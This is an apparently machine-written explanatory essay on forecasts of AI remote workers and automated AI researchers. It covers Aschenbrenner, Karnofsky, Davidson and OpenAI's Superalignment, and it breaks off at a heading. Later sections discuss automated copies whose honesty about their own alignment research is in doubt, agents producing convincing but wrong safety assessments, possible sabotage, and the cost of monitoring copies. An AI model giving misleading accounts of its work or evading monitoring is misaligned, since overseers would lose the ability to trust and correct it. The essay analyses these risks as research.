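# The Drop-in Remote Worker and the Automated AI Researcher in 2024 AI Strategy Writing

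## Background on AI workers, computing power and the forecasts before 2024

In 2024, two imagined AI systems became common in writing about the future of AI. One is the drop-in remote worker, an AI agent that a company could onboard like a new hire and then leave alone for weeks to do a job that people do on a computer. The other is the automated AI researcher, which could do the whole job of a researcher or engineer at an AI company.

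The remote worker is the broader idea. It covers bookkeeping, customer support and most programming, and its consequences are mainly economic, since firms could buy such labour the way they buy computing. The automated researcher covers a single occupation at a few companies. It matters because AI researchers build better AI, so a system that did their job would speed up the making of its own successor. A remote worker able to do every computer job could do AI research too, while an automated researcher might be useless at bookkeeping. A forecaster can therefore expect the automated researcher first.

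Leopold Aschenbrenner did much to popularize both ideas with *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, which he self-published in June 2024. He had worked on the philanthropic team of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then for about a year at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which fired him (Goldman 2026). The essay appeared two months later and went viral; Ivanka Trump praised it on social media (Fortune 2025). *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, published by Axios, summarized the 165-page essay in ten points for general readers. It cautioned that Aschenbrenner invested in AI and so had a stake in the forecast, and that most experts did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that matches people across intellectual work) to develop from the language models of the day. His hedge fund had passed $1.5 billion by October 2025 and nearly collapsed in July 2026,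 according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg 2026).

### Tokens, chips and copies

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces that are on average a little shorter than a word. Tokens also serve as a rough measure of work. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could sustain a coherent train of thought for some hundreds of tokens, or a few minutes of human thinking. Several months of human work would take millions. Forecasters use the same conversion to estimate, in "human-equivalents", how many people's thinking a stock of chips could match, and Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 million copies depends on it.

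To train a model, a program shows it enormous amounts of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it costs far less per hour than training. The weights are stored in a file, which its holder can load onto as many machines as they own, and each running copy has every skill that training produced. Adding a copy requires only available chips, while raising and educating another human expert takes decades. Inference compute, the computing power available for running a trained model, therefore determines how many copies can work at once. Researchers also need experiment compute to test ideas before a large training run, and within an AI company, training, inference and experiments compete for the same hardware.

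The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Companies own several generations of chips, so forecasters convert a mixed fleet into equivalents of one model, usually Nvidia's A100 from 2020 or H100 from 2022. In the number format common for training, an H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly three times the speed of an A100. A cluster of "a million H100-equivalents" has the computing power of a million H100s, whatever chips it contains. Real workloads run well below peak speed because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

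AI computing has grown so fast that writers measure the growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. Aschenbrenner relied on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which put the computation used to train GPT-2 (2019) at about 4×10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) and GPT-4 (2023) at 8×10²⁴ to 4×10²⁵ FLOP. He put the increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times.

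More chips account for only part of the progress, because researchers also find algorithms that reach the same result with less computation. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation, the same chips deliver ten times the effective compute. Aschenbrenner estimated that hardware and algorithms each contributed about half an OOM a year. He counted 4.5 to 6 OOMs in total from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he expected another 3 to 6, with a best guess of 5, by the end of 2027.

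His forecast of what those OOMs would achieve is less well supported. He assumed that an equal increase in effective compute would bring an equal improvement in ability, and he compared the last improvement to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He called such comparisons flawed and allowed that progress could stall if companies ran out of text to train on. He also left "unhobbling" out of his count of OOMs because he could not quantify it. This is his word for removing a limitation that keeps a model from using abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or time to think. Much of the step from chatbot to agent is unhobbling. A chatbot answers a message and stops, while an agent receives a goal, takes an action such as running a program or sending an email, gets the result back and takes the next action, until the task is finished or it gets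 stuck.

### PASTA and the argument from copies

The argument that copies of an AI system could transform the pace of research was already familiar by 2024. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set it out in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he defined PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many working together. He chose this definition partly to avoid the debate over AGI, since he thought something narrower would be enough to transform the world. He expected PASTA to emerge piecemeal, with some systems writing papers, others checking them for errors, and "manager" systems assigning the work.

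The economics come from a companion post, *The Duplicator*, about an imaginary machine that copies people. Karnofsky explained that in many growth models, more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people, so growth accelerates. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, and a copying machine would restore it. In his toy economy, 100 people produce 100 units a year, every ten units pay for one more copy of a person, and new ideas raise productivity by 5% in the first year. Growth looks modest at first, but the figures eventually exceed the largest number his spreadsheet can hold. When the population grows only at a steady exponential rate, the same spreadsheet runs for about 1,000 years without this problem. PASTA would replace the copying machine, because extra output could buy chips to run more researchers.

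The loop requires the population of researchers to grow faster than ideas get harder to find, a condition Karnofsky put in a footnote. Much of the later dispute over automated AI research is about that condition.

Karnofsky's original post gave neither a number of copies nor an amount of computing power. For the computing power, he turned to "biological anchors", a report by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague. His summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains that the report assumes a model about ten times the size of a human brain, trained by trial and error on tasks where a single attempt could take days, weeks or months of thought. At the prices of the time, such training would have cost around a million trillion dollars. Cotra projected when falling costs and rising budgets would make it affordable, and estimated a chance of transformative AI of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by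 2055. The technical reviewers objected most to the treatment of task length. If a model can learn a long task by practising its short parts, as language models learn to write essays one word at a time, training would cost far less.

In 2022, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimated how many copies of an AI could run. By then Karnofsky was describing an AI that could do anything "a human working remotely from a computer could do", which is close to the remote worker of 2024. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The computing power used for training could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate depends entirely on the ratio of the two numbers,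 both of which were rough guesses drawn from comparisons with the brain. Karnofsky noted that a later arrival date would mean more copies.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Karnofsky's account gave no timetable for the period between useful AI and full automation. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried to supply one in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain performs, so diagnosing a plumbing problem counts but fitting the pipes does not. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the needed changes within a year if they prioritized them.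 The AI must also be cheap enough to run in sufficient numbers to replace everyone who does the tasks.

Davidson treated the question as one of distance and speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to train the more capable system. His best guess was 10³² FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them, both counted with the algorithms of 2020, which leaves a gap of four OOMs. He thought anything from one to eight was plausible. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence among humans suggested a gap of two OOMs or less, and the improvement from one generation of language models to the next suggested about five. The speed is the growth of

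effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

In a simple version of the model, with human investment alone, crossing the gap took eight years at about half an order of magnitude a year. In a more careful simulation, also without help from AI, it took twelve years.

Once AI has automated part of the work, it speeds up the rest. If AI takes over a share *x* of all tasks, people can concentrate on the others, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−*x*). AI can also do far more of its own tasks, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks limit it. Davidson guessed that this limit was 1/(1−*x*)³, so automating half of all tasks would multiply output between two and eight times. With this effect included, his best-guess scenario took five years. Across 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions, the median was 2.9 years, and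 the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. That range is a fairer summary of the results than either single figure, and the model omits delays in deployment and any shortage of training data.

Davidson also calculated that computing power for running AI would be abundant. If AGI took 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run one copy, about ten H100s at peak speed, the world could run some 10 trillion AGIs by the time anyone trained the first. Dividing the training requirement by the running requirement gives the same figure if the training run lasts about four months. At the time, tens of thousands of people were developing software for leading AI systems. The abundance depends on training needing a very large amount of computing power. Davidson warned that if AGI needed less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, there might be too few copies to speed up research much. At 10²⁸ FLOP,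 with the same running requirement, the arithmetic gives about 100,000 copies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since used the same reasoning and reached a lower figure than 10 trillion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances of it, based on the clusters projected for about 2027.

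Trillions of AI copies would still share one stock of chips for their experiments. In Davidson's model, research labour can't fully replace experiment compute, so a shortage of compute can limit software progress even when labour is nearly free. He still thought AGI would more likely than not set off a software intelligence explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating progress from better software alone. One reason was his estimate that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had brought about 1.25 doublings in software quality. He called the spending data behind this estimate shaky, and a value below 1 would be evidence against such an explosion.

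### OpenAI's automated alignment researcher

On July 5, 2023, eight days after Davidson's report, OpenAI adopted the goal of building an automated researcher. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The team aimed to solve alignment for systems much smarter than humans within four years. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of computing power to multiply that researcher's efforts. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date.

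The announcement described the capability only vaguely. Leike gave more detail that month in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan 2023), an interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. He suggested picturing AI taking over one type of task after another across the whole team, rather than replacing employees one by one. To multiply research output by something like 100 or 1,000, he said, automation would have to reach 99% or 99.9%, which is Davidson's 1/(1−*x*) with *x* at 0.99 or 0.999. Leike divided the tasks into ordinary engineering, such as running experiments and reading the results, and the harder work of deciding which alignment questions to pursue. He expected the industry to automate the engineering anyway, and saw his team's job as automating the choice of questions.

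Leike spoke of "millions of virtual human equivalents" and of thousands of years of work every week. The two figures are consistent, since a million people do about 19,000 years of work in a week. He didn't estimate how many chips this would take. In his account, more GPUs would mean more AI. The 20% pledge covered the team's whole effort, including the research needed to build the system.

Filan asked Leike whether the plan was self-defeating, since a system able to do original alignment research would need creativity, planning and a good understanding of how AI can deceive people, and by then it might already be dangerous. Leike replied that the order in which these skills appear is an empirical question. He also argued that the automated researcher would not need long-term goals, because people could give it small, well-defined tasks and combine the results. Filan saw a tension between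 small tasks and 99.9% automation, since deciding what to work on is a large part of research. Leike answered that people could include the broader aims in the instructions and judge each proposed step, without waiting years to see whether a project had succeeded. This works only if good alignment research is easier to recognise than to produce, which Leike believed, though he conceded that experts disagree about which directions are promising.

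The 2024 idea of a remote worker drops this restriction, since the agent is meant to take away a large project and return weeks later with the work complete. Aschenbrenner knew the earlier proposals firsthand. Davidson thanked him for comments on the takeoff report, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to the Superalignment announcement. By the time his essay appeared, Sutskever and Leike had left OpenAI and the company had dissolved the Superalignment team.

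## The drop-in remote worker, as defined in June 2024

Aschenbrenner introduces the drop-in remote worker late in the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He describes an agent that joins a company and goes through onboarding like a new employee. It messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software and submits changes to its code. Given a large project, it can do "the model-equivalent of a human going away for weeks" and finish it independently.

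"Weeks" here measures the amount of work. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would produce a 40-hour week's 240,000 tokens in 40 minutes, although it might still spend days waiting for a colleague's reply or a test result. Aschenbrenner defines the worker by this comparison with an employee, but he doesn't say how often the agent may fail, how closely a manager may have to check it, or what it may cost. Davidson's threshold from a year earlier was stricter about cost and supply.

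Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 already had the raw ability to do a fair part of many people's jobs. But it had no long-term memory, couldn't operate a computer, answered without reasoning at length first, and had no information about the company it was supposed to help. He sorted the remedies into three "ingredients": onboarding, longer thinking, and computer use. With all three, he thought, a model only somewhat better than GPT-4 might be enough. The remote worker therefore depends more on these three pieces of engineering than on the growth in computing power that fills most of the chapter.

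### Onboarding through long context

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a bright new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or old messages, met anyone or seen the codebase. A month later, the hire is quite useful. Aschenbrenner proposes giving a model that month of background as text.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at one time. GPT-3's window held about 2,000 tokens and GPT-4's held 32,000 at release, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take more than a million by the time Aschenbrenner wrote. A million tokens is enough for handbooks, months of messages and a good part of a codebase. His best evidence that a model can learn from such material is a test with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Google put a dictionary and grammar materials into Gemini's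 window, and the model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person could after studying the same materials.

Reading doesn't change a model's weights, so the model loses what it learned this way once its context window is cleared. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that people turn study into lasting skill through practice, and that researchers had no equivalent way to move what a model learns in its window into its weights. A model working as an employee would therefore have to reread its onboarding material each time the window was cleared, which software can do easily as long as the material fits in the window.

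The agent's own work also has to fit in the context window. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, several months of work come to millions of tokens, which would overflow even Gemini's window before counting the company's documents. An agent on a long project would therefore have to choose well what to keep, write it down in notes, discard the rest and reread the notes later. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that longer windows had mostly helped models read more, and that models still went off track or got stuck when they had to write at length.

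### Longer thinking

Most valuable office work takes longer than the few minutes for which GPT-4 could think coherently. A software engineer spends weeks planning a project, studying the existing code, and writing and testing one part after another before submitting the result. Aschenbrenner proposed letting models think for far longer at run time, which uses more inference compute on each task. Assuming 100 tokens a minute and a 40-hour week, he converted tokens to working time as follows.

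| Tokens a model can use coherently | Equivalent human working time | Increase over ChatGPT in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

At 100 tokens a minute, four hours of work comes to 24,000 tokens, which is consistent with the row that equates half a workday with tens of thousands of tokens. The labels are loose because each row covers a factor of ten. In this row, 10,000 tokens correspond to an hour and 40 minutes, and 99,000 to about two working days.

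The rate of 100 tokens a minute is a guess based on the speed of a person's internal monologue. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, titled *questionable narratives of situational awareness* on its sister forum LessWrong, objected that the figure has no source and that thought consists of much more than inner speech. At 1,000 tokens a minute, every row would move by one OOM, and a workweek would take 2.4 million tokens. This wouldn't undermine Aschenbrenner's argument, which requires only that people spend vastly more thought on a project than GPT-4 could.

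The obstacle was GPT-4's inability to use the extra tokens well, not their price. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of GPT-4's output at launch, so a workweek of 240,000 tokens would have cost $14.40. Charges for the text an agent rereads at every step can exceed those for its output, but the total would still be small beside a professional's weekly wage.

Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. A model that got each step right 99.9% of the time and never noticed a mistake would finish a ten-step task correctly 99% of the time, but a thousand-step task only 37% of the time. People manage long projects because they notice when something looks wrong and go back. Aschenbrenner wanted models to learn to do the same, which he called a "System II outer loop", after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be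 enough. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts its weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

He was less confident in a footnote. The internet contains very little text that records someone's complete train of thought over a month-long project, so ordinary training gives a model almost nothing to imitate, and he wrote there that the ability would "require a new kind of training". That is more than a small tweak, and a sceptic in 2024 could fairly say he had restated the problem instead of solving it. But his guess about reinforcement learning turned out well. That September, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained this way to reason at length.

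### What a board game can show about thinking time

Aschenbrenner based his rough estimate of the value of longer thinking on research into the board game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes to play it. Jones used the AlphaZero method, in which a network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses those suggestions to look ahead through possible continuations. The network plays better with search than alone, so it improves by learning from games it plays against itself with search.

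The size of the search is easy to change after training. Jones took saved versions of the networks for the 9×9 board and let them examine from 1 to 512 positions per move. He rated them on the Elo scale that chess players use, with perfect play set at zero. A network with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the compute at play time. This trade-off held until the search shrank to a single position.

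A factor of 15 is about 1.2 OOMs, so 1.2 OOMs of thinking replaced 1 OOM of training. At that rate, the 4 OOMs between minutes and months in the table above would replace about 3.3 OOMs of training. Aschenbrenner rounded this down and wrote that if a similar relationship held for language models, 4 OOMs more thinking might equal 3 OOMs more training, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The exchange at first surprised Jones, who had assumed that improving play would take much less compute at play time than in training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position. This could well apply outside games. For example, a person who spends a week on one tax return doesn't need to get better at tax law in general.

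The Hex numbers are harder to apply to language models. A search of 512 positions is 2.7 OOMs larger than a search of one, so an increase of 4 OOMs lies outside the range that Jones tested. Within that range, the strength of any single network followed an S-shaped curve, and extra search eventually stopped helping. Hex also has exact rules and an unambiguous winner, which office work rarely has, and every additional position searched is a legal continuation of the game. A language model drafting a marketing plan has no such simulator, and can use its additional tokens to elaborate an early mistake.

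Jones warned that the smooth relationships he found might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Other researchers later found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024), but those are also small board games with exact rules, and the results provide little evidence about how much thinking can substitute for training. The Hex program also differed from GPT-4 because it could already use a larger search, while GPT-4 couldn't use more tokens. Jones's result therefore suggests that longer thinking would be valuable once models could do it, but provides no evidence about how hard it would be to teach them.

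### Using a computer as a person does

Aschenbrenner considered computer use the most straightforward of the three. ChatGPT in 2024 was like a person in a sealed room who could communicate only by text. Developers had begun to connect models to individual tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, but each connection took separate work. He expected multimodal models, which process images and sound as well as text, to make most of those connections unnecessary. Such a model could look at a screen, choose where to click or what to type, check the result and continue. It could then use any program a person can, join video calls, send email and edit shared documents.

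As Aschenbrenner noted, this ability is of little use without longer thinking. Filling in one expense form may take dozens of clicks, and an agent that can't recover from a wrong click will rarely finish. His example of an early remote worker was Devin, a programming agent. On SWE-Bench, a test of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, and with Devin's surrounding software it solved 14% to 23%. He added that he didn't know how well Devin worked in practice.

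### The computing power behind the forecast

The remote worker might need a model only slightly better than GPT-4, but Aschenbrenner expected a far better one. He estimated that effective compute would grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, which is the sum of two ranges.

| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
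| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs |

He thought 2 OOMs more computing power was very likely, which would take a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He considered 3 OOMs plausible, at a cost of more than $100 billion. His best guess for algorithms was 2 OOMs. Half an OOM a year from each source adds up to 4 OOMs over four years. His best guess of 5 in total fits if one counts the nearly five years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, or assumes the more expensive cluster. Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000, so if GPT-4 took three months to train, a company with that much more effective compute could train an equally good model in little more than a minute.

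Larger training runs also need more text, and Aschenbrenner worried about the supply. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, contained about 30 trillion after the removal of obvious duplicates. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but the benefit falls to almost nothing after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner expected companies to get around this shortage through methods in which a model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had done by playing millions of games of Go against itself. Longer thinking relied on much the same kind of training, so a failure of these methods would have weakened two parts of the forecast.

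In an addendum he explained why he put so much weight on the 2020s. He argued that forecasters should be uncertain about how many OOMs AGI requires and should ask when companies will pass through them. He expected about 10 OOMs in that decade and much slower growth afterwards, because spending can't keep multiplying once a cluster costs a trillion dollars and the one-time gains from designing chips specially for AI will run out. Someone who thinks AGI needs between 3 and 10 OOMs beyond GPT-4 will therefore expect it soon or much later, with a low probability in between.

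The forum post *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (mid-2026) rates the growth in effective compute so far as "on track" with Aschenbrenner's forecast. It relies on a June 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle, which found that the overall rate roughly matched the forecast, though individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below it. Both use public estimates because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. They also test only the growth of the inputs, not Aschenbrenner's assumption that equal growth brings equal gains in ability.

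In a letter to investors dated November 24, 2026, Aschenbrenner forecast "full-on superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, for 2028, as Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. He also projected that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, according to Huxiu's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026). He had projected the same rate in 2024.

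### The "sonic boom" in the economy

Davidson's takeoff model left out delays in deployment, but Aschenbrenner addressed them. He argued that a firm using a half-finished agent has to rebuild its procedures around it. Someone must connect the agent to the company's data, decide which steps to hand over and check its output. He called this tedious work "schlep". A finished remote worker would need much less of it, since it would use the accounts, documents and meetings that already exist for human staff.

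He thought the schlep might well take longer than the unhobbling. In that case, most firms would still be adapting to intermediate models when the drop-in remote worker arrived, and a large part of the economic value would come in one jump. He called this a "sonic boom" effect.

The claim is most convincing for firms that already employ remote staff and know how to give them work. Even there, an agent lacks things an employee has, such as a legal identity and responsibility for mistakes. Aschenbrenner allowed that regulation or social choices could slow adoption in medicine and law. Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate AI agents, went further in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, while taking seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself. His claim concerns the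 whole workforce, so a few occupations where the work is already digital and easy to check could still change suddenly.

Sceptics in 2024 also argued that most of the economy would adopt the new workers more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. The reply was that he might be wrong about the sonic boom, but slow adoption would hardly affect his main argument. A grocery chain that keeps its human bookkeepers doesn't slow AI research. Adoption by AI companies, and perhaps their suppliers, matters far more, and these firms have the strongest reasons to use the agents. Aschenbrenner made much the same point when he wrote that once models can automate AI research, "that's enough" to start the feedback loops.

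Slow adoption by other firms could still matter to the argument in two ways. Governments and voters may see little change in the economy while AI companies move far ahead, and Aschenbrenner expected governments to play a large part in the later stages. Slow sales could also leave the companies without money for $100 billion clusters. On funding, the evidence up to mid-2026 favours the reply. AI revenue was behind his sketch of about $100 billion a year, with the most generous count in March 2026 at about $60 billion, but investment in computing had run ahead of his projections, according to *situational awareness a two year scorecard*. Investors were willing to pay for the chips before customers had covered the cost.

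### Two meanings of AGI

Aschenbrenner explains what he means by AGI in several ways, one of which is the remote worker. He writes that the systems on course for 2027 will be able to automate "basically all cognitive jobs", meaning every job that people could do remotely. A few paragraphs later he complains that others have been watering down the term, and says he means a system that "could fully automate my or my friends' job", the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Elsewhere in the chapter he describes AGI as a set of models as smart as people with doctorates that can work beside us as colleagues.

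Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do AI research, millions of automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less and solve whatever still prevents the automation of everything else. A remote worker that can do any remote job would then follow soon after the automated researcher. Someone who expects an automated AI researcher by 2027 but doubts that this feedback loop will work well would need another reason to expect AI to replace human remote workers at the same time, such as better models and the three ingredients producing the general worker directly.

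Readers have interpreted the forecast differently. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, understood AGI as AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level, which is close to the wide meaning. The two-year scorecard uses the narrow meaning, the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and does not yet judge the forecast. If models could do that work at the end of 2027 but still failed at accountancy, the forecast would be right by the scorecard's reading but wrong by Kannegieter's. Mowshowitz (2026), in the weekly newsletter *AI #195*, treats the two milestones separately. He wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers, "or even AIs capable of all remote work", might or might not arrive within a year. His "even" implies that he considers the general worker harder to achieve.

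The forum critic's related complaint in *questionable narratives of situational awareness* is that Aschenbrenner never settles on a definition of AGI, and that the standard of a person with a doctorate would exclude most people from general intelligence. The critic would define general intelligence as the ability to learn and to plan one's own learning. A preschooler has that ability and GPT-2 had none of it, so the comparison between them holds only for a few narrow skills, such as producing plausible sentences. The automated researchers at the top of Aschenbrenner's scale do learn for themselves, so the scale does not measure the same thing throughout.

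That objection is sound when applied to the scale. It is weaker against the remote worker, because an employer can see whether a job gets done without first defining intelligence. But the definition includes onboarding, and a real job keeps changing after the first month. An agent that can't learn as it works would have to compensate with notes and a very long context window, and whether those are enough depends on the job.

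### Unhobbling and the missing unit

The critic's other main objection was to the word "unhobbling". Aschenbrenner maintained that GPT-4 had roughly the raw intelligence of a smart high-school student and that most of its failures came from fixable constraints. The critic argued that this lets Aschenbrenner dismiss any counterexample, because whenever GPT-4 fails at a task that a high-school student finds easy, he can answer that the ability is there but hobbled. The critic also accused him of using "OOM" for computing power, algorithms and ability, so that a reader can't tell which is growing.

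The criticism of OOMs is too broad. People can count the operations in a training run, and they can measure a better algorithm by how much less computation it needs to reach the same result. Aschenbrenner's total includes only those two quantities. He left out unhobbling because he had no unit for it, yet he judged that its gains were "at least" roughly similar in size to the others, a comparison that needs a common scale.

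He did have some conversions. Each asks how much more training, or how much larger a model, would have brought the same improvement on a particular test:

- Human raters liked a small model that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback as much as an untuned model more than 100 times its size.
- Prompting a model to reason step by step was worth more than ten times the effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems.
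- Epoch AI surveyed techniques of this kind, including tools and scaffolding (software that organizes a model's work), and found typical gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks.

The answers differ because the tests differ. A technique worth a factor of 100 for pleasing raters may be worth nothing for bookkeeping. Nobody had a figure for a whole job. Multiplying the factors would also count some gains twice, since several of the techniques help a model in the same way.

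Unhobbling can be tested, despite the charge that no evidence could count against it, because a tester can hold the underlying model fixed and change everything around it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this with GPT-4 on a set of tasks for agents. The base model alone succeeded on 5% of them. The version that OpenAI had tuned for release reached 20%, and better tuning, tools and scaffolding raised the figure to nearly 40% by 2024. GPT-4's base model evidently had abilities that its first users couldn't use. The experiment can't show how much more ability was left to find, and Aschenbrenner's forecast of a remote worker built on a slightly better GPT-4 assumed that enough was left. Companies have since built all three ingredients into commercial agents to some degree, so testers can now check that assumption against actual remote jobs.

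## The automated AI researcher and the estimate of 100 million copies

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner explains why he expected AI research to be easier to automate than most jobs. Biologists need laboratories, but researchers and engineers at the leading AI companies can do all their work on a computer. They read papers, come up with a question or an idea, code an experiment to test it, interpret the result and start again. The main physical limit is the computing power for the experiments.

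He called the job "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things" and noted that several of the decade's biggest advances were small changes. One rescales the numbers that pass through a neural network, and another, the residual connection, adds a layer's input to its output. These examples are weak evidence that the job is straightforward. A one-line change to the code can still be hard to find because many other one-line changes do nothing, and an automated researcher would have to work out which ones deserve an expensive test.

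His other reasons are better. AI researchers know their own job thoroughly, so they can tell when a model does it well, and their employers have a strong incentive to automate it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that AI research has many clear measures of success and that AI companies hold unmatched data on how their own staff work. The co-authors include Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Aschenbrenner also argued that if AI research is easier to automate than biology, very rapid progress could begin before AI helps anyone build extreme new bioweapons, so the world would miss the warning that an earlier biological incident might have given.

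A year before Aschenbrenner's essay, Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, expected the language models of 2030 to do almost all mathematics research, because a computer can check a proof. In AI research, he expected them to run the experiments and write up the results while people chose the questions and judged the answers. Aschenbrenner, who commented on a draft of that forecast, expected an automated researcher that would also choose the questions, and he expected it about three years sooner.

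### What the copies could do that people can't

Aschenbrenner warned readers against picturing 100 million junior interns. He asked them to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher behind many of the company's most important advances. The copies would also have advantages that no human team has:

- They could read every machine-learning paper, think through every experiment the company had ever run and learn from one another's work.
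- They could write millions of lines of complex code, keep the entire codebase in view and spend the equivalent of decades checking it for mistakes.
- The company would train and onboard a single copy and then duplicate it.
- They could share what they were working on directly, perhaps by reading each other's internal states, and so coordinate better than people do.

The single onboarding is the easiest of these to believe, since a program can load the same text into a million copies. Shared learning is harder to believe. In the version Steinhardt described, each copy works out small adjustments to its weights from its recent experience, and a central server averages the adjustments and applies them to every copy. A million copies learning at human speed would gather more than 2,500 years of experience a day. But this needs models that learn lasting skills as they work, which those of 2024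 couldn't do. Without that ability, the copies would have to rely on notes. Copies of one model also tend to overlook the same mistakes, which makes them less reliable at checking each other's code.

Aschenbrenner expected the copies' skills to be uneven. By the time a model was as good as a human researcher at the hardest part of the job, it would already be far better than a human at the parts that are easier to train, such as coding. He counted this as an advantage for research, but it makes the copies harder to supervise.

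### Using the copies for alignment research

In *Superalignment*, a later chapter, Aschenbrenner proposes putting the copies to work on alignment, as OpenAI had planned to do in 2023. People would first align systems somewhat more capable than themselves, perhaps using AI assistants that point out suspicious lines in a long program, or tools that detect lies from a model's internal activity. If people came to trust those systems, they could have millions of copies align the next generation, which would be too capable for people to check. He wants companies to be willing to give this work a large share of their computing power, and to have extremely high confidence in their methods before each further OOM.

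He also listed reasons to worry. A company can't rely on the copies to say whether their alignment research has worked, because their honesty is in doubt. Alignment research may also be harder to automate than capabilities research, since it has fewer trustworthy measurements. An international race would push companies to assign the copies to capabilities research instead of alignment.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no copy tries to sabotage it. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. Agents could therefore produce safety assessments that are convincing but wrong, and a company could release a misaligned system by mistake. Experiments so far cover the part of the work that is easier to measure. In August 2026,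 Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear), and the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. The agents had a score to improve for each failure, which the vague tasks lack.

Aschenbrenner thought that monitoring the copies might require as much computing power as running them. His estimate of 100 million copies does not account for this. If monitoring took half the chips, the rest could run 50 million copies.

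### The calculation

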